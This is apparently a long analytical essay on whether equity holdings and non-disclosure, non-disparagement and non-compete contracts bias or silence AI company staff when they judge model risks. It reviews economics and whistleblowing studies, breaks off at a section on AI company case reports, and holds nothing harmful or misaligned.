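All of these experiments concern advice that benefits the adviser. But a researcher who warns that their own company's model is dangerous is arguing against their financial interest, so disclosing that they own, for example, $5 million of the company's shares should make the warning more believable.

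### From a few dollars to several million

The most obvious difference between these experiments and an AI company is the size of the stakes. The experiments don't establish that millions of dollars distort judgement more than $3 or €15 does. Moore and colleagues found no clear effect from how they paid people, but their test was too small to rule one out. A large stake also gives people a stronger reason to think carefully.

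Equity rewards accuracy to some extent. Employees who wrongly believe their company is safe may keep their shares too long and lose a lot of money, which gives employees a financial reason to look for dangers that could lower the share price before they can sell. They have no such reason to look for harms that would fall on other people or arrive after they have sold. I therefore expect equity to bias estimates of those harms more than estimates of the company's own prospects.

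AI researchers are also experts, while most of the participants were students or other volunteers. The results from the auditors are the best evidence that professional training doesn't remove the bias, and neither age nor years of experience made a difference to it within that group. But the auditors' average age was only 29, and the cases were hypothetical. Expertise could help a researcher notice a real danger or think of reasons to dismiss it.

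The experiments were short, whereas a researcher may hold equity for years. That longer exposure could also either strengthen or weaken the bias. Chen and Gesche suspect that long exposure to commissions makes biased advice harder to undo, though they tested only a single bonus. But over several years a researcher will see a lot of evidence, some of which may be too clear to explain away.

Telling people about the bias is unlikely to fix it alone. In the lawsuit experiments, people who had been warned about the bias tended to expect it in their opponents and not in themselves. Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case worked better. An AI company could similarly ask a team to write down the strongest reasons against a release before deciding.

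Companies also rarely rely on one person's judgement. In experiments on second opinions, advisers gave less biased advice when they worried that a second adviser would expose them. But review by colleagues is less useful if they share the same bias. Suppose ten reviewers each estimate the chance of a serious fault, with independent errors of about 10 percentage points and a shared tendency to guess 5 points too low. Averaging their answers cuts the independent error to about 3 points but leaves the shared 5-point underestimate unchanged.

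The agents who advised buyers and sellers were reviewers of this kind. When they suggested changes to a valuation, most of the changes made it more extreme in their own side's favour. Some of this may have been sensible bargaining advice, since sellers can benefit from starting high. A safety review is not a negotiation, so that reason would not justify slanted advice there. A reviewer from outside the company would be less likely to share the team's bias.

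## Observational studies of other professions: stakes, optimism and reporting

Studies of people at work involve much larger stakes than the laboratory experiments did, but people with a large stake usually differ from others in other ways too. The strength of a study's evidence depends on its comparison group and on whether people had a reason to fake the beliefs it measured.

### Mortgage managers who bought houses

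House prices in twenty large US metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks helped drive the rise through securitisation, which means bundling mortgages and selling investors a claim on the payments. After the crash, many people suspected that securitisation managers had seen it coming and kept selling, which would have been selective disclosure. Another possibility is that the managers believed what they told their clients and had judged the market badly.

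Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tried to find out whether the managers believed what they said about house prices by looking at the homes they bought for themselves. A manager who tells a client that house prices are safe may be lying to win a sale, but has nobody to deceive when buying a second home. The managers' purchases cost about $760,000 on average, so anyone who expected prices to fall by 30% had a strong reason not to buy, since the loss on such a home would be nearly $230,000.

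Cheng and his co-authors sampled 400 mid-level managers who had registered for the industry's largest conference in 2006, with extra people from the firms most involved in the crisis. They traced the managers' homes through public records and compared the managers with two other groups of 400. The first group was stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also did well in the boom, but had less reason to know about mortgages. The second group was lawyers outside property law who were similar to the managers in age and location.

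The table shows annual transactions per 100 homeowners. "Bought" means buying an additional home or moving to a more expensive one, and "sold" means selling a home without replacing it.

| | Managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
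| Sold, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Managers who foresaw the crash should have bought fewer homes than the others or sold more, but these managers did neither. In 2005 they bought considerably more than the analysts, and the gap was wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further than in New York. The comparison with lawyers is weaker, because the differences in buying were too small to rule out chance after adjusting for age and for owning several homes. The figures are therefore good evidence that the managers did not secretly expect a crash, and weaker evidence that they were unusually optimistic.

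Some of the 400 managers issued and sold the mortgage investments, while others bought them. The public most suspected the sellers of knowing better. Yet measured against simply keeping the homes they had started with, the sellers' own home trading between 2000 and 2010 did about 6 percentage points worse than the buyers'. This is consistent with the experiments in which people who expected to persuade others became more confident themselves, but it could also be because optimists were more likely to choose selling as a job.

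The most obvious confounder is income, since people with large bonuses buy houses. Among home buyers, managers' average income was 37% higher in the boom than before it, while analysts' was 16% higher. If the managers had expected the bonuses to stop, they should have chosen cheaper homes relative to their incomes, but the average price they paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income. When Cheng and colleagues compared managers and analysts at the same 19 firms, the managers still bought more in 2002–2003 and in 2006–2007, though the difference in 2004–2005 was not significant. The researchers could not see people's other investments, so a few managers might have bet against housing elsewhere, but doing so was difficult and costly.

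The study cannot establish why the managers were optimistic. Their pay may have biased them, or they may have picked up their colleagues' optimism. The evidence available at the time might also have misled a rational person. Cheng and his co-authors say that their tests do not separate these explanations, and they had no measure of how much each manager stood to gain from the boom.

Lawsuits after the crisis turned up emails in which people in the industry called particular mortgage products garbage. These emails are compatible with the home purchases, because a trader could despise one product and still expect house prices across the country to hold. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company could know that one model has a serious flaw and still sincerely believe that the company has its systems under control. An outsider who asked only about the general belief would get an honest answer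 and never hear about the flaw.

The study would be hard to repeat with AI researchers. Buying or keeping shares in their employer reveals what they believe about its profits, which could be large even if its models are dangerous. No private purchase would usefully reveal their beliefs about the worst risks, since an investment that pays out after a global catastrophe is worth little to anyone.

### Optimism about the employer's own shares

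Employees' private decisions about their retirement savings also reveal what they believe about their employer. *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (Benartzi, 2001) examined US plans in which employees could choose where to invest some of their contributions. They put 10.37% of that money into company stock at companies whose shares had done worst over the previous ten years, compared with 39.70% at companies whose shares had done best. Their choices did not predict how the shares would do next, so their enthusiasm did not come from useful inside knowledge.

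In *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied 94,191 savers. When company stock had done well, people put more of their new contributions into it, as in Benartzi's study, but moved some of their existing savings out of it. The second decision is closer to the one that AI company staff face in a tender offer, when they choose how much of a holding to sell. The finding counts against the idea that people who have grown rich on their employer's shares can no longer consider selling them.

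Companies may also take employees' optimism into account when they decide how to pay them. In *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, Bergman and Jenter (2005) examined why companies give ordinary employees options when cash looks like the better way to pay them. An ordinary employee of a large company has almost no effect on its share price, so options should do little to motivate them. Options also make employees' savings depend on the same company as their jobs, so a sensible employee should value the options at less than they cost the company.

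Bergman and Jenter show that a listed company doesn't necessarily gain by paying employees in options they overvalue. Suppose an employee thinks a $100 share is worth $150. If the company offered one share in place of $150 of salary, the employee would do better to take the cash, buy a share on the stock market for $100 and keep the other $50. The company therefore gains from its employees' optimism only if they prefer its options to anything they can buy for themselves, or if the market is overpricing the shares too.

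Staff at an unlisted AI company can't easily buy its shares on a market, so an optimist who wants a large stake has to get it mainly by working there. This makes the limit that Bergman and Jenter describe much weaker, and equity can be a cheap way to hire people who believe in the company.

They tested their theory on 2,171 listed US companies between 1992 and 2003. Companies whose shares had risen most in the previous year granted ordinary staff options worth $21,155 on average, compared with $7,850 at companies whose shares had done worst. The medians were far lower, at $2,838 and $1,116, so a minority of very generous companies accounts for much of the difference in averages. A shortage of cash does not seem to explain the grants, because companies with more cash granted more options.

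Bergman and Jenter inferred employees' optimism from past share prices, relying on earlier research that linked the two, rather than asking employees what they believed. A company whose shares have risen may also be growing and need to compete harder for staff, which could be another reason to grant options. The version published two years later, Bergman and Jenter (2007), also claims only that companies use options widely when employees are *likely* to be too optimistic. For AI companies, the study is better evidence about who accepts a job paid in equity than about how the equity affects them afterwards.

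### Bets inside Google

In the mid-2000s Google measured its employees' optimism more directly in a large experiment with prediction markets, where staff traded contracts that paid out if a stated event happened. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the traders as a group consider the event about 70% likely. If events priced at 70% happen only 60% of the time, the market is too optimistic.

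Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found an optimistic bias in Google's prediction markets, and it was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. If good news had justified both the higher share price and the higher forecasts, the forecasts should have proved accurate. Instead, staff seem to have become too hopeful when the shares rose. Their own holdings may have been the reason, although a rising share price can also improve the mood of employees who own no shares.

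New employees tended to be on the optimistic side of the trades. If bias simply grew with the value of a person's shares, long-serving staff should have been more biased, because they had probably gained much more from Google's rise. New staff may have been optimistic because enthusiasts apply for jobs, or because they had not yet seen many projects run late. Employees who sat within a few feet of each other also traded similarly, so colleagues who review a model together may well share a bias.

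Google is much more like an AI company than a mortgage firm is, and its staff were forecasting matters they knew about. But prediction markets inside companies have few traders and weak incentives, and *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) adds that some traders may have biases or ulterior motives. The share price also changes for all staff at once, so comparing one day with another cannot separate staff with a lot of equity from those with little.

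### Stock options and silence about false accounts

The studies described so far concern what people believed. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether employees with more stock options are less likely to report wrongdoing. It covers US companies that shareholders had sued for issuing misleading accounts. Such accounts usually make a company look more profitable than it is, which raises its share price and the value of its employees' options. An employee who exposes the accounts would therefore lose money.

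The sample contained 784 lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), a copy of the university's press release. The comparison group was every company in a large executive-pay database that had not been accused of misreporting. According to Posner (2016), a blog post from a US law firm, the accused companies granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.17% of their shares before the misreporting, 2.49% during it and 1.67% after its discovery. The average at the comparison companies was 1.62%.

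Most of the gap with other companies existed before any misreporting began. If the 1.62% average also applied then, the accused companies were already 0.55 percentage points above it, and the gap grew by another 0.32 points during the misreporting period. The accused companies already gave out a lot of options, and companies that do so may differ from others in age, industry and culture.

Call and colleagues then compared accused companies with each other. Those with an employee whistle-blower had granted options on 1.37% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 2.44% at those without one. (The overall average of 2.49% is higher than both, so the three figures must cover slightly different companies or periods.) Employees' total holdings were 3.47% of shares at companies with a whistle-blower and 6.14% at those without.

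These percentages amount to fairly small sums per person. In a hypothetical company worth $1 billion with 1,000 ordinary employees, options on 6.14% of the shares would cover about $61,000 of stock each, and options on 3.47% about $35,000. The employees' paper gain would be smaller, because they have to pay the exercise price. If differences of this size affect whether anyone speaks up, the holdings at Anthropic or OpenAI could have a much larger effect. But it seems at least as likely that something else about the companies explains part of the pattern.

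According to Posner, the researchers call their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not see why employees did or did not report. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees and finds the evidence puzzling in several respects. Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the researchers, was less cautious in the press release, saying that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. Fortune (2017) wrote that the tactic of spreading options around "seems to work".

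The extra grants have a good alternative explanation. Bergman and Jenter found that companies likely to have inflated their earnings granted 13% to 23% more options than companies that had not. They had predicted this because managers who know their shares are overpriced have a reason to pay staff with them instead of cash. A dishonest manager could therefore hand out more options without thinking about whistle-blowers. The grants might still keep staff quiet, but that would be a side effect.

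The lower rate of whistle-blowing needs a separate explanation. Employees with many options may have understood the fraud and kept quiet to protect their options, which would be selective disclosure. Or they may have noticed the same odd transactions as everyone else and sincerely concluded that there was an innocent reason, which would be biased judgement. Counting whistle-blowers cannot distinguish between the two. The frauds at companies that granted many options may also have been harder for ordinary staff to see.

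Loyalty could also affect whether employees report wrongdoing. *When Employees Speak Up*, a conference paper on employees who serve as confidential witnesses, uses 1,447 shareholder lawsuits filed between 2002 and 2022. It predicts that new or dissatisfied staff will be more willing to come forward. If so, a company that treats its staff well and pays them in options could have few whistle-blowers because people like working there. But Bergman and Jenter found that companies with more options also grow faster, so they should have more new staff and more people willing to speak. In that respect, loyalty makes the silence at option-rich companies harder to explain.

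The accused group also includes only companies that somebody sued. If options kept everyone at a company quiet and its fraud never came to light, the company would be missing from that group and might even be in the comparison group, so the study could understate the effect. The study also counts only reports that reached regulators or the press, so it misses employees who raised a problem with a manager and got it fixed.

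Employees with options may help make their company's profits look better, as well as stay silent about problems. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary staff received more pay in options, their companies did more to make profits look better. They did so mainly through real decisions, such as delaying useful spending until the next quarter, rather than through accounting estimates. This would make sense if ordinary staff were involved, because they have more influence over spending and sales than over the accounts. The researchers also tested whether a shortage of cash or overpriced shares explained the pattern, and concluded that neither did.

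The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), a summary of the research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that monitors seem to pay more attention to financial reporting when ordinary staff receive large equity grants. Public companies have auditors and regulators who know how to recognize false accounts, but AI safety testing has fewer settled standards, so staff at an AI company may have more room to act on their incentives.

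### Sponsorship, payments and shares in medicine

A link between money and favourable findings can also arise without biased judgement, in medical research for example. A drug company may sponsor a trial by paying the hospital that runs it, and may pay the lead investigator personally for advice or lectures. The investigator may also own shares in the company. The trial's results affect the value of those shares, but not a lecture fee that has already been paid. A study that counts all three as "financial ties" is therefore weak evidence about the effect of equity in particular.

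If published trials with sponsors favour the drug being tested more often, the cause may be selective publication. Suppose researchers run 40 equally good trials, 20 with a sponsor and 20 without, and half of each group favour the drug. If all the independent trials are published, 50% of them are favourable. If the sponsors publish all ten of their favourable trials but only five of the unfavourable ones, 67% of their published trials are favourable, even though every investigator judged the evidence correctly. Comparing the published trials with a list of trials registered before they began would reveal the missing five.

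Study design can have the same effect. A sponsor may compare its drug with a weak dose of an older one, and the investigator then accurately reports that the new drug did better. Testing for bias in the investigator's judgement would require giving the same data to people with and without ties to the sponsor and comparing their conclusions. At an AI company, the corresponding steps are choosing the tests, deciding whether to release the results and interpreting the scores. Management may control the first two, so the public record could be one-sided even if the researchers are unbiased.

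### Surveys of AI researchers and the problem of selection

Comparing AI researchers' survey estimates of risk across employers would not isolate the effect of equity. People at different companies see different information and have different colleagues. They also chose where to work, and this selection can bias the comparison in either direction.

Suppose equity has no effect on anyone's opinion, and half the researchers in a field put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and half at 5%, for an average of 15%. A company hires 100 of them, including 40 for a safety team that attracts only the worried half. The other 60 are evenly split. The company's average is then 19%, so its staff look more worried than the rest of the field.

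Suppose worried staff then become unhappy with management. If 40 of them resign and the company doesn't replace them, the average falls to 15%, the same as in the whole field. If 60 resign, it falls to 10%. A survey could therefore find company researchers more worried than others, equally worried or less worried, depending on when it took place, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Even within one company, a link between holding more equity and worrying less about risk would not show that one caused the other. Equity vests over time, so if worried people leave early, the long-serving staff who remain will have more equity and less worry, even if equity has no effect on how they judge risk.

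Companies may want some of this selection. Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, consider three economic reasons for the practice: to motivate people, to attract a particular kind of employee and to persuade people to stay. The last two concern who works at the company, so equity could change the range of opinion there without changing any individual's opinion.

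A better survey would cover the same people repeatedly, including after they leave, and record their equity each time. It would also compare employees whose equity differs for reasons they did not choose. Suppose a company sets each grant in dollars and its valuation then doubles. People who joined a month before the rise would have received twice as many shares as people who joined a month after it for the same job. If the two groups had similar views on risk when they applied but differed a year later, equity would be a plausible cause. The survey would need their views from before they joined because the later group might include more people attracted by publicity about the higher valuation.

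### How closely each study resembles an AI company

The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on the kind of stake, the kind of work and how quickly the person could discover a mistake.

| Study | Route it bears on | Main rival explanation | Likeness to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: mortgage managers' homes | Biased judgement, as opposed to selective disclosure | Higher bonuses, or evidence that misled everyone | Medium: experts facing a rare disaster, but no measure of equity |
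| Benartzi and Choi and colleagues: retirement savings | Biased judgement about the employer's value | Habit, or simple faith in past returns | Low: ordinary savers, and no question of danger |
| Bergman and Jenter: option grants after share price rises | Selection, with optimists accepting equity | Growth and competition for staff | Medium: similar pay, but optimism is inferred |
| Cowgill and colleagues: Google's prediction markets | Biased judgement | Good mood, or enthusiasm among new staff | High for the workplace, low for the subject of the forecasts |
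| Call and colleagues: options and whistle-blowing | Selective disclosure, though biased judgement would look the same | Overpriced shares, loyalty and the type of company | Medium: equity and silence, but about false accounts |
| Holderness and colleagues: options and flattering profits | Biased judgement or deliberate cooperation | Other changes at companies that raise option pay | Low to medium: ordinary staff with equity, but closer outside monitoring |

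## Studies of restrictive contracts: what they do to speech

Contractual bans on speech are easier to study than shareholdings in one respect, because a new law can lift such bans for many people on the same day. Laws of this kind took effect in three US states in 2019 and 2020, and economists have compared what employees said before and after.

### Three state laws and millions of reviews

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studies laws that stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. The paper uses "NDA" for both confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, because employers often combine the two and the data do not distinguish them.

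| State | In force from | What employees could now reveal | Contracts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2019 | Any unlawful act in the workplace | Old and new |
| New Jersey | 18 March 2019 | Details of discrimination, retaliation or harassment claims | New only |
| Illinois | 1 January 2020 | Alleged unlawful employment practices | New only, and only terms the employer imposed without bargaining |

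All three laws left trade secrets protected. They also banned retaliation against employees who used their new freedom to speak.

The researchers looked at reviews from between January 2015 and June 2021 on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers from one to five stars. Suppose the average rating fell from 3.6 to 3.3 in states with a new law, and from 3.6 to 3.5 in other states. A recession or a change to the website might explain part of the first fall, but it should lower ratings in the other states too. The researchers would therefore subtract the other states' fall of 0.1 and attribute the remaining 0.2 to the law. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that ratings in the two groups of states would have changed by the same amount if no state had passed the law.

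That assumption was doubtful because the three states also passed other workplace laws around the same time, including rules on harassment training. Sockin and colleagues therefore added a comparison between industries. In a 2017 survey, 70% of workers in professional and technical services reported being bound by an NDA, compared with 41% in construction. The NDA laws should affect reviews most in industries where NDAs are common, while a law that improved every workplace equally wouldn't change the gap between industries. This comparison still relies on the assumption that, without the NDA laws, the gap between high-NDA and low-NDA industries would have changed in the three states as it did elsewhere. The gaps had moved mostly in parallel before the laws, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

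In an industry with average use of NDAs, the laws lowered ratings by about 0.16 stars, or nearly 5%. The share of one-star reviews, which averaged 14%, rose by more than two percentage points. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the disadvantages of their workplace and no more on the advantages. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%, though from only about 2% of reviews. The researchers published a revised version of the study in 2026, and Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the revised results as a 6% fall in ratings and a 24% rise in mentions of harassment.

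Reviews on Glassdoor are anonymous, but reviewers can choose to show their job title. About 16% of those who gave three stars or fewer hid it, and the laws reduced that share by nearly a quarter. Readers find a review more useful when they know the writer's job, so the laws seem to have made critical reviews more informative as well as more common. Glassdoor had made titles harder to hide in December 2018, just before California's law took effect. Concealment also fell in the other states then, so comparing against them should remove most of this effect.

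With only three states, chance could produce a difference between them and the rest. To check, the researchers assigned the three laws to randomly chosen states 500 times. About 5% of these random assignments showed a larger fall in ratings than the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not a remote one. New Jersey's law, the narrowest, had no significant effect on its own.

The laws also came soon after the #MeToo movement, in which many people publicly accused powerful men of sexual harassment. Ratings in the affected industries dipped when newspapers reported the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017, but this faded before the laws took effect. News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the states passed the laws and accounts for 20–30% of the effects.

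The reviews do not show when the bad treatment happened, so worse treatment could in principle explain the lower ratings. The researchers think this is unlikely, since employers who can't hide misconduct have more reason to prevent it. The laws both narrowed contracts and banned retaliation, so the study can't isolate the effect of the contracts.

If the results are right, employers look better than they should wherever broad NDAs still bind their staff. A jobseeker can't correct for this by subtracting 0.16 stars from every employer, because employers with more to hide probably gain more from silence. In the published version, the fall in ratings was concentrated among employers with already low ratings, and the differences between employers grew. The 2022 draft included a caution about the second finding and reported more negative reviews at well-rated employers too, so the evidence on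 how the fall varied between employers is weaker than the evidence that ratings fell overall.

A fall of 0.16 stars is small, but Glassdoor's anonymity already gave reviewers some protection. Lifting a restrictive clause could make a larger difference to researchers who issue warnings under their own names, because they have more to fear from it. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened NDAs that covered misconduct, newspapers and other business media published more about the affected companies, especially about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles were more negative and moved share prices more. The effect was concentrated among companies with large workforces and a lot of media attention. OpenAI and Anthropic get that attention, but they employ far fewer people than most famous companies.

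### Clauses that no court would enforce

On Glassdoor, employees also gave lower ratings for career opportunities and senior management. The new laws protected only statements about unlawful conduct, so some employees apparently felt freer to speak than the laws had made them. People can also feel more restricted than they are. The best evidence of this concerns non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to leave for a competitor.

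Some US states, including California, refuse to enforce non-compete clauses. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to see whether this changed the clauses' effect. People with non-competes changed jobs less often, and were less likely to go to a competitor when they did, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. They received about as many job offers as other people, but even in states that do not enforce non-competes, they often gave theirs as an important reason for turning an offer down.

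An earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), reports that employees refused about 40% of competitors' offers at least partly because of a non-compete. People who thought that their employer would sue and that a court would enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to refuse an offer because of it. Employees whose company had reminded them of the clause were 39 points more likely to refuse, and once the researchers took reminders into account, the link between beliefs about enforcement and refusals became much weaker.

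These are correlations. An employer may send reminders mainly to people it expects to leave, or ask for non-competes in jobs that people leave less often anyway. *Clause and Effect*, a field experiment by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, removes some of this doubt. It randomized which of about 14,000 job offers from two finance firms to freelance recruiters included a non-compete. Leaving it out increased movement between competing employers by 36–52%. Many of the recruiters seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended. Similarly, some of Google DeepMind's UK staff found the lifetime ban on criticism in their contracts only after Sofia Liguori's interview in October 2026.

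Workers' beliefs about whether non-competes are enforceable have little to do with the law where they live. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that about 75% of employees in states that enforce the clauses believe they are enforceable, as do about 70% in states that don't, according to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship. Prescott and Starr conclude that such mistakes probably cause people to miss better jobs. When they told workers what the law was in an experiment, the workers' beliefs changed, but the clause was still a factor in whether they would leave for a competitor.

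Obeying a void clause can be sensible. Suppose a researcher is certain of winning in court but thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will sue, and that a defence would cost $100,000. If the researcher can't recover that money, the clause has an expected cost of $20,000 even though it is void. Others obey for reasons unrelated to courts, and some people in the survey said they felt obliged to keep a promise they had signed.

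An employer risks little by including a term that a judge would strike out, so Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that the law should penalise companies for putting clearly unenforceable terms into mass contracts, since companies know the law better than the people who sign. Starr and colleagues similarly advise legislators to reduce the use of non-competes, not only make them harder to enforce. If non-disparagement clauses work the same way, a company helps its staff more by deleting the clause than by keeping it and promising not to use it.

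### From changing jobs to speaking in public

It is uncertain whether non-disparagement clauses work the same way as non-competes, because nobody has run the same survey or experiment on public criticism. Someone who ignores a non-compete usually gets a better-paid job, and the new employer may help with legal costs, whereas criticising a former employer usually brings in no money, and a journalist is unlikely to pay for a lawyer. Even a small risk of a lawsuit might therefore keep a person quiet, so a void clause could deter criticism more than it deters job changes.

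On the other hand, suing a critic draws attention to the criticism, which makes a company's threat to sue less believable. It is also easier to criticise an employer anonymously than to hide a new job at a competitor. And someone who believes lives are at risk has a stronger reason to defy a clause than someone who wants a higher salary.

Sockin and colleagues collected a few cases that concern speech directly. Pariss Athena described on a podcast the racism she had experienced as an intern at a large technology company. She then remembered that she had signed an NDA and asked the host to take the episode down almost as soon as it appeared. A lawyer who advises employers recommends sending the writer of a bad review a copy of their agreement and a list of possible legal claims, because this may persuade them to remove the review. More than 100 companies have sued Glassdoor to find out who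 wrote a review, mostly without success. These cases show that reminders and threats silence some people, but they don't show how often this happens.

AI researchers are better paid than most of the workers in these studies and can more easily afford legal advice. But education doesn't seem to protect people. About 30% of those who had ever signed a non-compete said one had affected a decision to stay or leave, compared with 41% of signers with a postgraduate degree. This may be because highly educated people get more offers from competitors or have employers who are more willing to sue.

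### Thirty people who reported wrongdoing

Surveys of ordinary workers include few people with something serious to reveal. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) instead examines 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent up to three hours on each, using interviews and press reports, and gave a range wherever some cases were unclear.

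Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) asked whether access to information, reputation or money explains who exposes corporate fraud. In Beri and Baker's cases, which include safety violations and government misconduct as well as fraud, access to information is the most obvious requirement. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and most of these were executives or mid-level staff. Only one clearly hoped to gain social standing. Money helped motivate eight, but only four used an official process that could have paid them, so the cases don't show how people would respond if rewards were widely available.

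At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral reason for reporting, and at least ten had a grudge. People often have more than one motive, and whistleblowers prefer to describe the flattering ones. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, but they were still judging motives from published sources.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed at least six, and at least four received death threats. About half suffered career damage. Between 17% and 30% benefited, including Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a Californian energy company and received $2.5 million from the settlement.

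Fear of retaliation made at least 13 people hesitate, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report. Fear of legal consequences affected at least five, did not affect 12 and had an unclear effect on the other 13. So legal threats were sometimes an obstacle even for people who eventually spoke, but the risk to their jobs and friendships was more common. Concern about the effect on the organisation, the category closest to worry about a falling share price, clearly affected only two. That is weak evidence about equity because 43% of the cases involved governments, which have no shares.

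At least 77% of the whistleblowers first reported the problem while they still worked at the organisation, and half went first to someone inside it. By their last report, at least 83% had reported it to someone outside. An exit agreement would have come too late to stop most of the first reports. It could still have stopped later reports by people who had already left, and by then a public warning may have been the only option they had not tried.

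The sample can't explain why others stayed silent. Suppose 1,000 employees know about a danger, 900 of them are morally troubled by it, and ten report it, including nine of the troubled ones. Then 90% of the whistleblowers and 90% of the silent employees have a moral motive, so the motive doesn't explain who spoke. Beri and Baker gathered some information about silent colleagues but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

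The rate of retaliation could similarly be too high or too low. Newspapers may prefer stories in which an employer punishes a whistleblower, which would inflate the rate. But people who expected severe punishment may have kept quiet, which could lower it. The 30 cases also exclude anyone whom a contract silenced completely, so they cannot show how many warnings such contracts prevent.

### What companies and employees may lose

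Companies say that limits on speech let staff discuss problems openly inside the organisation and let both sides settle disputes privately. The evidence for these benefits is thin. The Upjohn Institute reports that advice to management in Glassdoor reviews rose by 6% after the state laws, though it would be expected to fall if free speech made staff more guarded with their bosses. But this advice is public, and an employee who posts it may still leave it out of an internal memo.

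The experiment with freelance recruiters found no sign that removing non-competes caused secrets to leak, and its results were precise enough to rule out even small effects. But every contract still included a confidentiality clause, so the experiment supports removing extra restrictions only if that clause stays.

Some harassment victims would prefer to take a payment and keep the matter private. A law that stops them from promising silence may leave them with a smaller settlement or none, because the employer is paying partly for privacy. Sockin and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but point out that such payments are hard to study because they are usually secret.

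There is better evidence of harm to people who were not part of any dispute. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, followed more than 50,000 US start-ups from 2014 to 2022. After states weakened NDAs in sexual harassment cases, the affected companies hired fewer women and received less venture capital. The researchers attributed the fall in hiring to companies' fear of legal trouble. The companies also promoted more women, and more of their male managers left.

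An AI company that could no longer silence critics might similarly avoid hiring people it expected to become critics. A researcher who had published warnings about catastrophic risk could find it harder to get a job there. The law would then give employees more freedom to speak, but fewer of them would have criticisms to raise.

Some other employers seem to have responded by fixing problems they could no longer hide. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after states limited NDAs, workplace safety and other conditions improved and employers filled vacancies faster. The paper is an early draft, so this result may change.

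### Criticism, illegal conduct and unpublished research

The Glassdoor and press studies are the closest evidence on criticism, and they suggest that restrictive contracts reduce it. But the laws these studies rely on protect only people who reveal unlawful conduct. California's law was already in force when OpenAI gave departing staff its 2024 release agreement. That law would have done little for a researcher who thought the company tested its models too hastily, unless hasty testing was illegal.

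The evidence on reports of illegal conduct is more direct. Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment complaints to the EEOC, the US anti-discrimination agency, rose by 26% after the three states narrowed NDAs. They could not compare industries for these complaints, so #MeToo may explain part of the increase. Inspections prompted by complaints to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, did find a significant rise in OSHA inspections initiated by whistleblowers at workplaces in states with such laws.

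EEOC complaints increased after the new laws, even though contracts could not lawfully prevent them before. If NDAs had deterred people from filing, they did so through fear or misunderstanding, as unenforceable non-competes do. An exit agreement's small-print exception for government agencies, like the one in OpenAI's release, may therefore help fewer people than its wording suggests.

None of these studies measures whether contracts keep research unpublished. The state laws left trade secrets protected, and an AI company could claim that the results of an internal safety test are trade secrets. The biologists accepted lower salaries for permission to publish, which shows that scientists value that freedom but not which findings reach the public without it. For a direct test, a company would have to lift confidentiality from safety results for some research teams and not others, then let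 outsiders compare what each team found with what it published.

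## Case reports: what AI company staff said, and what they stood to lose

No AI company is known to have run such a test, so evidence from inside the companies comes from individual cases in which someone signed a letter, resigned or criticised an employer while holding equity. One case cannot establish what caused a person's choice, but it can rule out the simplest explanations, such as that people with equity never speak against the company that granted it.

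### The letter for Sam Altman's return

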